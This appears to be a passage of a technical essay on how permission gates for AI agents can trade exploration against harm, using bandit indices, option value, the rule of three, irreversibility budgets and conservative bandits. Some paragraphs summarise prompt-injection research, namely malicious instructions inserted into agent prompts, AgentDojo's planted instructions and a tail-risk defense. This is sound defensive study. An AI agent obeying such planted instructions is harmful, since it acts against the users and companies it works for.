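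The index favors options with less evidence behind them, because there is more to learn about them. Weber compares two drugs with β at 0.9. The first has worked in two of five patients and the second in six of thirteen. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the second drug has the higher estimated success rate (47% against 43%). But the first has a slightly higher index (0.5163 against 0.5156), so the next patient should get the first drug.

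Weber points out that once switching to a sure payment is best, staying with it is also best, because nothing more is learned about the abandoned option. So blocking a class of actions permanently can be the right choice here, as in Wei's model. The shortsighted gate errs by blocking a class without accounting for the value of the information that further permissions could provide.

The theorem that the index is optimal requires the options to be independent and each option to stay the same while nobody is using it. Agent actions often break both conditions. A successful deletion in one database is evidence about deletions in another, and a blocked command may become more dangerous when someone changes the software around it. Scully and Terenin argue that comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent sure one often still works well in such cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees that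 it is optimal.

### How many future requests count?

Discounting shortens the horizon. With a constant discount factor β, the current request and all later ones together have the same weight as 1/(1 − β) undiscounted requests. In the example, exploring is worth its expected harm only if β exceeds 35/36, or about 0.972. It isn't worth it at 0.95, because the total weight is then only 20 requests.

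The discount factor can also represent the chance that the company will replace the agent or drop the task. If there is a 1% chance of this after each request, the expected number of requests is 100, which is enough to justify a trial. If the company also values each request 2% less than the one before, that discounting alone would leave the equivalent of 50 requests. Together, the two give a β of 0.9702 and a horizon of about 34 requests, which is slightly too few to justify a trial.

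Whether replacing the agent resets the count depends on the source of the harm. If deleting old invoices is dangerous because a court wants them, the earlier result still applies to a new agent. If the old agent tended to pick the wrong invoices, the result is weak evidence about its successor. In the second case, a company that receives five requests a month and changes agents every six months has only 30 requests per agent, too few for exploring to be worth the expected harm.

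Exploration should also happen early. In the example, a trial is worth 2.8 with 50 requests ahead. If the company blocks the first 20 while it decides whether to explore, a trial is worth −1.2.

### Does irreversibility favor waiting?

If the company keeps a file, it can still delete it later, but deleting the file closes off that choice. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) analyze the same asymmetry in land use and show that keeping a choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks. Henry's example was a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will approve irreversible projects too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

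The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete an archive. Deleting it now saves $100 in storage this year. There is a 90% chance that nobody will ever need it, in which case deleting it now or next year brings another $500 in savings. Otherwise, deletion costs $3,000. The expected value of deleting now is

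$100 + 0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $3,000 = $250

which looks acceptable. But suppose that a lawsuit will end within the year and settle whether anyone needs the archive. The company can then wait and delete only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × $500 = $450. Without the lawsuit's outcome, waiting and then deleting would be worth only $150. The quasi-option value is the difference, $300, and the company should delete now only if this year's saving exceeds that amount. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the same rule for business investment: go ahead only when delay costs more than the information it would bring is worth.

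*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later economics paper, finds that the argument for caution holds more widely than previously recognized, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

The company will learn how the lawsuit ends whether or not the agent deletes anything. But if it wants to know how well the agent chooses which archives to delete, and can find out only by letting it try, a year of blocking leaves the company as uncertain as before. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call the first kind of learning "independent" and the second "dependent". They accept that the case for some development is stronger when only development produces the information.

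Fisher and Hanemann also think economists should check whether getting the information requires development. Drilling is the way to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but botanists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. They consider the second situation more typical of environmental decisions. They add that if a little development reveals nearly everything, there is no reason to do more. In the 36-request example, a single use is enough.

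Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies this distinction to AI regulation. In the model, a planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b per unit and may also cause damage d, with probability μ, and the planner can detect the damage only by adopting. If the planner can reverse the adoption later, adopting fully at first is worthwhile when

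μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight of the second period. (The draft's proposition has a minus sign in the denominator, but the algebra in its proof gives a plus.) With b at 1, d at 10 and δ close to 1, the planner should accept up to about an 18% chance of damage, compared with 10% if there were nothing to learn.

If adoption can't be reversed, a planner who would have adopted AI anyway should slow down to avoid being stuck with the damage, while one who would have rejected it may have reason to adopt a little in order to learn. When a laboratory can supply the information instead, learning is never a reason to adopt faster.

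A company can usually reverse a gate's decision to permit a class of actions, even when it can't undo the actions themselves. After a harmful deletion, for example, it can block the next one. This is why the worked example can count the harm from only one use of a harmful class. That would be wrong if other software came to depend on the agent's access and the company could no longer withdraw it.

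Irreversibility also affects which case to try first. To learn how well the agent selects archives, the company could start with archives that could not be relevant to any pending lawsuit. The trial would be just as irreversible, but the company would lose little option value.

### One scale for benefit and harm

Subtracting harm from benefit requires a common unit, which designers of test environments simply choose. In a database scenario from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that overwrites the database's structure in one step gains 2 points for speed and loses 10 for irreversibly destroying data. Five speed bonuses therefore offset one data loss, and the data's owner might reject that exchange rate.

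One reply is that any gate that permits some risky actions and blocks others is already trading harm against benefit, and writing down the exchange rate at least lets people dispute it. The decision may also be the same across a wide range of rates. In the example, the break-even number is 36 requests if harm is weighted at 10, and 3,996 if it is weighted at 1,000. A class with 20,000 expected requests exceeds both numbers. A class with 200 exceeds only the first, so the company would have to settle the disagreement over the rate before deciding whether to explore.

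This reply is weaker for harms that people refuse to trade off against benefits. For these, a gate can set a separate limit on harm. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes a gate that lets an action proceed only if its expected loss is below a set threshold and no greater than the loss from abstaining. The probability of a loss above the threshold must also stay under a limit. The gate uses the value of information only to decide whether to run further checks before acting. If a loss of 10 counts as too large, the class in the worked example has an 80% chance of exceeding the threshold, so this gate would block it even if a million requests were still to come. The company would give up a large expected gain, but no amount of convenience could override the limit on harm.

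### Where does the 20% come from?

The answer depends heavily on the initial probability, or *prior*, and a gate may have little basis for choosing one. If the right prior is 5% rather than 20%, the break-even number is 171 rather than 36. Asking a language model for the prior may not help. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports that when a model was asked how confident it was in its answers to factual questions, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Correcting the scores using questions with known answers reduced the gap to about 3 points.

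They also found that even a small reasoning model could follow the best policy in a version of the Pandora's box problem when they supplied the probabilities. Estimating the probabilities accurately was harder, and their method of correcting the estimates depended on known outcomes, which a gate doesn't have for a class of actions it has always blocked.

The best defense of using a doubtful prior is that false blocks tend to last longer than false permits. Suppose 100 requests are coming and the gate's prior probability that the class is harmless is 20%. If the right figure is 2%, exploring loses about 7 on average. If the prior is 5% and the right figure is 50%, the gate never explores and gives up an expected gain of 45.5.

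This defense assumes that the loss from a trial is limited. Suppose the company has overlooked a 1% chance that a use costs 10,000 instead of 10, leaving a 79% chance that it costs 10. The expected loss from the first harm rises from about 7 to about 107, and the break-even number rises from 36 to 536. The answer now depends mostly on a guess about a 1% chance of catastrophe. A doubtful prior therefore matters much less when something outside the model, such as a $50 refund limit, caps the loss.

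### When other people bear the cost

The calculation so far counts everyone's gains and losses, but only some of them may affect the company that runs the gate. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that firms adopt a new technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) likewise concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to limit AI's risks as much as society would want.

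In the worked example, suppose the company bears 2 of the 10 units of harm and its customers bear the other 8. A harmful first use, which also brings the company a benefit of 1, leaves it with a net loss of 1, so the company breaks even on exploring after 4 requests rather than 36. With 20 requests ahead, the company expects to gain 3.2 and its customers expect to lose 6.4. If the company bore less than 1 of the 10 units, it would gain from every harmful use and have no reason to stop after the first.

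Making the company pay for all the harm would restore the original break-even point. That works for a lost invoice whose owner notices and complains, but less well for a leaked address that nobody traces to the agent. A promise of compensation also doesn't show that the customers agreed to the risk.

Other people can also benefit from a trial, which strengthens the case for running one. If ten companies each expect 10 requests of the same kind, none of them has enough to justify exploring alone. Together they have 100, and one trial would be worth 12.8 to the group if the class were harmful at all ten companies or at none. Each company would prefer another to go first. In Keller and Rady's model, this preference leads to less experimentation than would be best for the group, although companies that can watch one another will still experiment at beliefs too pessimistic for a company on its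 own. A vendor that runs the gate for all ten could choose where to hold the trial, but the chosen customer would then face an 80% chance of harm largely for the benefit of the other nine.

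## How many permissions does it take to measure a rare, severe harm?

In the worked example, a single trial shows whether a class of actions is harmful, because a harmful class does damage every time. But many dangerous classes do damage only occasionally. An agent might delete thousands of old records before it deletes one that a court has ordered the company to keep, so a few harmless deletions would reveal almost nothing about that risk.

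### The rule of three

Suppose each permission does harm with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n permissions in a row do no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n permissions all turn out harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 harmless permissions, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

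The acceptable rate of harm depends on the stakes. If a deletion saves $20 and a wrongful one costs $200, permitting deletions pays as long as fewer than 1 in 10 do harm, and about 30 harmless trials are enough to show this. If a wrongful deletion costs $200,000, the limit is 1 in 10,000, and showing that the rate is below it takes about 30,000 harmless trials, or 82 years at one deletion a night. If one of the trials did harm, the company would need about 47,000 trials, because the upper bound on the harm rate after n trials would rise from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

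A vendor with thousands of customers might collect data on 30,000 permitted deletions in a day, but if the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000, those deletions have a 95% chance of causing at least one $200,000 loss. In general, a trial long enough to rule out a given harm rate with 95% confidence has a 95% chance of causing the harm at least once if the rate is really that high.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in clinical trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its use in medicine to 1975 and warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A gate could similarly overestimate the risk of a class of actions. After 30 harmless permissions, the bound is 10% even if the class is safe, because 30 permissions provide little evidence. If a gate blocked every class with a bound above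 1 in 10,000, it would block every class it had not already permitted 30,000 times.

### The same average harm at a thousand times the cost

The worked example changes a lot if the harm is rare. As before, there is a 20% chance that the class is harmless, each use brings a benefit of 1, and a dangerous class causes an average loss of 10 per use. But now that average comes from a loss of 10,000 in 1 use out of 1,000.

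Suppose the gate again permits requests until the first harm. Given enough requests, a dangerous class runs 1,000 times on average before it is blocked, bringing in 1,000 and then losing 10,000. The net loss is 9,000. With N requests, the expected total is

0.2N − 0.8 × 9,000 × (1 − 0.999ᴺ)

The last factor is the chance that a dangerous class does harm within N requests. It is close to 1 when N is large, so the expected loss from exploring approaches 7,200. Exploration is therefore worthwhile only above about 36,000 requests, compared with 36 in the original example. With 100 requests, exploring had an expected gain of 12.8 in the original example but has an expected loss of about 665 here.

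| How often a dangerous class does harm | Cost of each harm | Average uses up to the first harm | Expected net loss if dangerous | Break-even number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every use | 10 | 1 | 9 | 36 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 360 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 360,000 |

In every row, each use of a dangerous class loses 9 on average, but the rarer the harm, the more uses it takes to discover the danger. If dangerous classes cause harm on every use, one harmless use raises the probability that a class is safe from 20% to 100%. If they cause harm once in 1,000 uses, one harmless use raises it only to 20.02%, 1,000 harmless uses raise it to about 40%, and 3,000 raise it to about 83%.

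The information is worth the same as before, but it now costs a thousand times as much. The calculation also assumes that the company can survive a loss of 10,000.

### Why the average observed loss is usually too low

So far, a dangerous class has caused only one size of loss. Real losses vary, and they can be *heavy-tailed*, which means that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. Suppose a class of deletions causes losses like these:

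| Loss | Chance per use | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 10 | $1 |
| $200 | 1 in 100 | $2 |
| $4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $4 |
| $80,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $8 |

The true average loss is $15 per use. But if the company permits 100 deletions, there is about a 90% chance that it sees neither of the two largest losses, and then the observed average will be around $3. If each deletion is worth $10, the class appears to earn $7 per use when it loses $5.

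The estimate improves slowly with more data. After 1,000 deletions, there is still a 90% chance that the company has never seen an $80,000 loss, in which case its average loss per deletion is around $7. If it has seen one, that loss alone adds $80 to the average. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but any one company will usually get a figure that is much too low and occasionally one that is much too high.

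One response is to limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that take several steps to complete a task. Before each step, the system generates 200 possible versions of the agent's next output and scores the danger of each with rules and a language model. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving the most weight to the very worst. If the result exceeds what remains of a risk budget shared by all the steps, the system rejects the action and tries another. After repeated failures, it stops the task.

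Across four language models, attacks that insert malicious instructions into the agent's prompt succeeded 77% of the time with no defense and 45% with a defense that used a tail measure. When an ordinary average replaced the tail measure, the success rate was 79%, so the defense no longer helped.

The method is useful when the danger is visible in what the agent might do. It is weaker for very rare outcomes, because 200 samples have only a 2% chance of including something that happens once in 10,000 samples. The scores are also predictions of harm, so if neither the rules nor the language model has information about a court order, generating more versions of the deletion won't reveal it.

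### What reliability engineers found

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

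One of the two possible shortcuts Butler and Finelli examined is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. When they applied this method to six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it, and the engineers would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test cases, Knight and Leveson found many more joint failures than independence would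 predict. A company that runs two safety checks in a row and multiplies their error rates is also assuming that the failures are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long clean record should lead someone to expect. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, they calculate the probability of another t failure-free hours as

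t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. By the same formula, an agent with 1,000 harmless deletions has only about a 3% chance of completing another 30,000 without harm. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone can't justify extreme confidence in a system. Most of the confidence would have to come from earlier evidence, such as experience with very similar products, and they thought such evidence was usually weak for software.

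In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar arithmetic to automated cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years to drive. To estimate a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same precision, a gate would have to permit about 960,000 actions, of which about 96 would cause harm.

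One objection is that nobody starts from total ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to an engineering mailing list, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem pointed out that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road. It is therefore more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. Accounting for that initial confidence can reduce the number of miles needed, but the researcher found that strong claims remain hard to prove and still depend heavily on it.

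### When permissions don't add up

The rule of three assumes that every permission is an independent draw from the same source. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption when it defines a model's reliability as its chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. The assumption is unlikely to hold over 30,000 agent actions.

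The count may have to start again when the company replaces the model. If an agent deletes 100 records a day and gets a new model every six months, each model makes about 18,000 deletions. If the harm depends on how the agent picks records, even 18,000 harmless deletions would only bring the upper bound on the harm rate down to 1 in 6,000 before the count started again. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with bug fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the new version.

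The permissions may also come from different settings. Suppose an agent has made 30,000 harmless deletions, 27,000 of them in test databases. Only the other 3,000 are evidence about live databases, so the upper bound on the rate of harm there is 1 in 1,000.

Finally, one event can affect many agents at once. Suppose a fleet makes 300 deletions a day for 100 days without harm. If harm occurs only when something misleads the whole fleet, such as a faulty date in a shared system, the company has 100 independent observations, one per day. The upper bound on the frequency of bad days is therefore about 3%, and a single bad day could result in 300 wrongful deletions.

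### The irreversibility budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated this kind of shared event. In their main setup, 50 purchasing agents work for one company. Each can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often, and the company is willing to risk a total of $250,000 per trading day. It can usually recover about three-quarters of an order's value if it reverses the order. Then a supplier's price alert briefly makes every agent a hundred times as likely to place an order.

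When the gate checked only the individual limits, it approved every purchase. The fleet exceeded the company's risk limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With 10 agents it stayed within the limit, but with 200 it reached 9.7 times the limit, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times. The multiples grew this much because the simulation kept the limit at $250,000 while total risk rose in proportion to the number of agents. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate more risk than that. Even so, the simulation shows that a gate can apply every individual limit correctly and fail to control the total.

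Their solution is an *irreversibility budget*, a running total of losses the company might not recover. Before each purchase, the system reserves 52% of the purchase's value, which should cover the unrecoverable loss 95% of the time. It refuses any purchase that would take the total over the limit. None of the 300 runs exceeded the limit, but the system allowed only 14% of the purchases that the price alert prompted. Stopping the fleet after losses had appeared worked less well, and losses reached 2.2 times the limit when they were observed late.

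The budget depends on deducting the right amount for each action. When the price alert also cut the recoverable share of an order's value from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the account still showed it safely within budget. Deducting half the correct amount for every action caused overruns in 32% of runs.

Real agents seem to respond similarly to shared events. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined records from AgentDojo, a test in which agents working on different tasks encounter the same planted instruction. On average, an instruction led 84% of the agents to take the same outside action.

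To price an exploratory permission, the company needs to know the severity of the class, but the permission is supposed to reveal that severity. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend setting prices too high when in doubt, because this leads to too many refusals, which people can notice and correct. But if the system assumes the worst about every unfamiliar action, a single trial could use up the whole budget.

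### Can near misses replace disasters?

A company may be able to learn about severe harm from smaller mishaps, which happen more often. Kalra and Paddock note that researchers could test automated cars' injury and crash rates with a few million miles of driving. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, defines a *near miss* as an unplanned event that could have caused harm but didn't. For example, an agent has a near miss if it deletes the wrong record and an employee restores it from a backup.

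Near misses are especially useful when a disaster requires several things to go wrong. Suppose a deletion does severe harm only if the agent picks the wrong record (1 in 20), a court has ordered the company to keep that record (1 in 50 of those), and the backup fails (1 in 10 of those). The overall rate is

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The company could estimate the first rate from 1,000 deletions, which would include about 50 wrong choices. It could estimate the second from its lawyers' records and the third from practice runs at restoring backups. Estimating the three rates this way would take far fewer than 30,000 deletions.

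Researchers use related methods to study rare failures in language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a failure more common by partly reversing a change made in training, measures the higher rate, and uses it to estimate the original one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the riskiest questions to a much larger number of users.

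These methods can estimate how often an agent would try to delete the wrong record without anyone losing a record. They can't measure how much the loss would harm the record's owner. The forecasts also depend on the test questions being representative of the ones the model will get in use.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also mislead if the company measures each one separately. Suppose a recent software migration made court-protected records look old and also disrupted their backups. If backups fail half the time for those records, the true rate is 1 in 2,000, five times the estimate. Practice restorations on ordinary records wouldn't reveal this, just as testing three programs separately doesn't reveal how often they fail together.

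Another approach is to assume a fixed ratio between minor and severe events. The intensive care guidelines describe Heinrich's proposed ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and one major injury. They point out that it was only an estimate, although people often call it a law. A company needs to see severe harms before it can work out its own ratio. If one of its 330 recorded incidents was severe, the 95% confidence interval for the severe share runs from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 60.

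Some disasters may also happen without smaller failures that would help predict them. Engineers can often predict when a beam will break by observing how it bends under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually lacks this kind of continuity, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. An agent could handle thousands of files without a near miss and then send a password to the wrong person. If a gate blocks every action in a class, the company also gets no near misses from that class to learn from.

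## Can a gate explore while keeping total losses within a budget?

A company that can't measure a severe harm in advance can still limit how much it loses while it learns. Stripe's risk team did this with a fixed monthly sum. A company can also tie the limit to what the baseline earns, so that ordinary operations pay for exploration. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) shows how to do this. Its example is a fictional company, Zonlex, whose website earns a little from every click. The manager suspects that a different page would earn more, but the company needs cash and must never fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue. Ordinary bandit algorithms experiment most at the beginning, so they could break this limit almost immediately.

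The baseline here is the current page. Let μ₀ be its average reward per round, and let r_s be the average reward of the arm chosen in round s. A *conservative bandit* algorithm must satisfy

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

at every time t, where α is the fraction the company is willing to lose (0.1 for Zonlex). The budget is the left side minus the right side, and it must never fall below zero.

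### How Conservative UCB works

Wu and colleagues adapted a standard bandit algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". UCB always plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its average reward, which favors arms that have done well and arms that nobody has tried much. Their version, Conservative UCB, adds a check. In each round it does the following:

1. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound on each arm's average reward.
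2. Pick the arm with the highest upper bound.
3. Calculate what the budget would be after playing that arm if every arm's true average were at its lower bound.
4. Play the arm if this pessimistic budget is zero or more. Otherwise, play the baseline.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the baseline earns 0.5 per round. The constraint requires only 0.45 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried arm might earn nothing, so its first trial could use up 0.45 of the budget. The gate therefore needs nine baseline rounds before it can try the arm in round ten. If α were 0.05, it would need 19 baseline rounds first, and if α were 0.01, it would need 99.

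Later trials use less of the budget as the arm's lower bound rises. At a lower bound of 0.3, a trial uses 0.15 instead of 0.45, and the algorithm also reduces the amount it counts for all earlier trials of that arm. Once the lower bound passes 0.45, every trial of the arm adds to the budget.

This can take a while. With four alternatives, a 1 in 10,000 chance of error and the simplest confidence bounds that Wu and colleagues suggest, an arm that averages 0.6 keeps a lower bound of zero for about 140 trials. Offsetting those trials takes about 1,260 baseline rounds, even though the arm is better than the baseline.

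### What the caution costs

Wu and colleagues prove that over n rounds, with K alternatives to the baseline, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most a constant times

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, which UCB would also pay. The second is the penalty for respecting the constraint. In the example, 1/(αμ₀) is 20, so the penalty is 20KL. Because it hardly grows with n, it becomes negligible per round if the company keeps going long enough.

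They also prove that any algorithm that meets the constraint must sometimes incur a penalty of order K/(αμ₀), even if the company checks its total only at the end. Conservative UCB's worst case is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

An obvious alternative is for the company to play the baseline until its budget could cover everything an ordinary bandit algorithm might lose, then let that algorithm run freely. Wu and colleagues' analysis made this look much worse, because it multiplied the ordinary regret by 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding a penalty.

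Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the earlier analysis had greatly overestimated how many baseline rounds are needed. Suppose the ordinary algorithm falls at most 3√t behind the best arm after t rounds. Over a million rounds that comes to 3,000, which would take 60,000 baseline rounds to offset at 0.05 each. But the constraint also allows a loss of 0.05 in every exploring round, so the baseline rounds only have to offset the amount by which 3√t exceeds 0.05t. That amount peaks at 45, when t = 900, so 900 baseline rounds are enough however long the algorithm then runs.

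Their more precise penalty, leaving out logarithmic factors, is

KΔ₀ / (αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is how far the baseline falls short of the best arm. In the example, the penalty is about 13K if the best arm earns 0.1 more than the baseline, and about 3K if it earns 0.01 more. Caution is cheap when the baseline is already nearly as good as the best arm.

Wu and colleagues' simulations used a baseline that earned 0.5 on average, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. One set varied α with the length fixed at 10,000 rounds, and the other varied the length with α fixed at 0.1. Averaged over about 4,000 runs, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. It made little difference whether the algorithm knew the baseline's average in advance or had to learn it.

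These results assume that each arm's average stays fixed. If an adversary can choose the alternatives' rewards, the penalty in Wu and colleagues' bound rises to KL²/(αμ₀)², so the factor of 20 in the example becomes 400. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase. The adversarial case matters for gates because someone who plants instructions for an agent can also change what a familiar kind of action does.

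### Learning from similar cases

A company's usual policy may choose different actions in different cases. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by a list of features and assumes that the action's average reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. The algorithm takes the most promising action only if the constraint would hold under the worst weights consistent with the data.

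For a deletion, the features might include the record's age and whether a backup exists. One trial would then also provide evidence about similar deletions, so the gate wouldn't have to learn about each class separately. In this model, the penalty for caution no longer grows with time.

Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 actions with four features each, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. Their algorithm followed the baseline at first, then approached the unconstrained version's performance. It never broke the constraint, which the unconstrained version broke in many of the first 1,000 rounds. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extended the approach to neural networks, so rewards don't have to be a weighted sum of features.

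### Why early versions were too cautious

*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its exact budget. That version's regret was almost the same as with no constraint, so most of the regret the constraint added in this simulation came from uncertainty about the budget.

The improved algorithm differs from the original in two ways. First, it adds up the rewards it has received and subtracts a single allowance for luck, instead of using a pessimistic estimate for every arm. Second, if the most promising arm is too risky, it plays the most promising arm that the budget allows. For example, if the budget didn't allow a gate to permit a deletion, the gate might permit the agent to move the record to an archive.

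Garcelon and colleagues tested the changes on 70 simulated problems with ten arms each. Regret fell by more than 51% even in the problem with the smallest improvement. The new budget estimate alone reduced it by 43%, and the new way of choosing arms alone by 12%. In a test with real ratings of 40 jokes, where the algorithm had to learn a new user's taste, the improved algorithm had less than half the regret of the earlier one.

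They also considered a manager who checks the total only periodically. The algorithm can then explore early and make up the loss with baseline rounds before the next check. This reduces regret, and if the checks are far enough apart, the penalty in their bound disappears. A company might accept this for its monthly revenue, but a recovery in the agent's total by the end of the month doesn't help someone whose records disappeared earlier.

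Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, found another source of excess caution. When the baseline's average reward is also uncertain, a simple check compares the new action's lowest plausible average with the baseline's highest. Suppose the two actions are identical and each has a plausible average between 0.4 and 0.6. With α at 0.05, the check calculates 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.17 and rejects the new action, although it can't be worse than the baseline. Cheng's method instead directly bounds the difference between the two averages.

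Early pessimism can also last. Cheng simulated runs that began with 20 observations, all from the baseline, like the log of a gate that has never permitted anything else. Over the next 200 rounds, an algorithm that compared the actions directly but never revised its early charges against the budget chose the baseline 91.8% of the time. Algorithms that revised the charges but didn't compare the actions directly chose it 80% to 84% of the time. An algorithm that did both chose it 12.1% of the time.

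### If the baseline is to block

Zonlex earns money whenever it plays the baseline, but a gate usually gains nothing by blocking an action. If the baseline is to block every deletion, μ₀ is zero and blocked requests add nothing to the budget. A first deletion might do harm, so the pessimistic budget after it would be negative, and the gate would never permit one. In the formula, the penalty KL/(αμ₀) grows without limit as μ₀ approaches zero.

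Kazerouni and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the baseline always earns at least some positive amount. Deb and colleagues have the same problem, but they measure costs instead of rewards and allow a total of at most 1 + α times the baseline's. If blocking has zero cost, the allowed total is also zero, whatever α is.

A designer could accidentally hide this problem by rescaling the rewards. Wu and colleagues require average rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a harmless deletion is worth 1, a harmful one −10 and a block 0. Rescaled to fit that range, a harmful deletion is worth 0 and a block about 0.91. With α at 0.1, nine blocked deletions would now allow one that could lose 10, although the company has earned nothing. A percentage limit makes sense only if zero on the scale means no gain and no loss.

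The budget therefore has to come from the agent's ordinary safe work. In the database example, the baseline would be the current gate, which permits backups and index rebuilds but blocks deletions. Suppose this work saves the company $200 a day. With α at 0.1, it adds $20 a day to the budget. If a mistaken deletion could cost at most $500, the company could afford a first trial after 25 days.

The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much a longer trial would need. Before the first deletion, the harm rate could be anything up to 100%, so the charge is the full $500. After n harmless deletions, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. If the gate applies this bound to all n deletions, the total charge is

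n × 3/n × $500 = $1,500

however many deletions there are. If the gate never revises its early charges, they add up to about $7,800 over 300 deletions. The table shows how long the company would have to save for 300 harmless deletions, ignoring the benefits of the deletions themselves.

| Largest possible loss | Saving time if the gate revises charges | Saving time if it never does |
|---|---|---|
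| $50 | 8 days | 39 days |
| $500 | 75 days | 390 days |
| $200,000 | 82 years | 426 years |

A real algorithm would need somewhat more, because its confidence bounds have to hold at every check and not just once.

### Setting money aside

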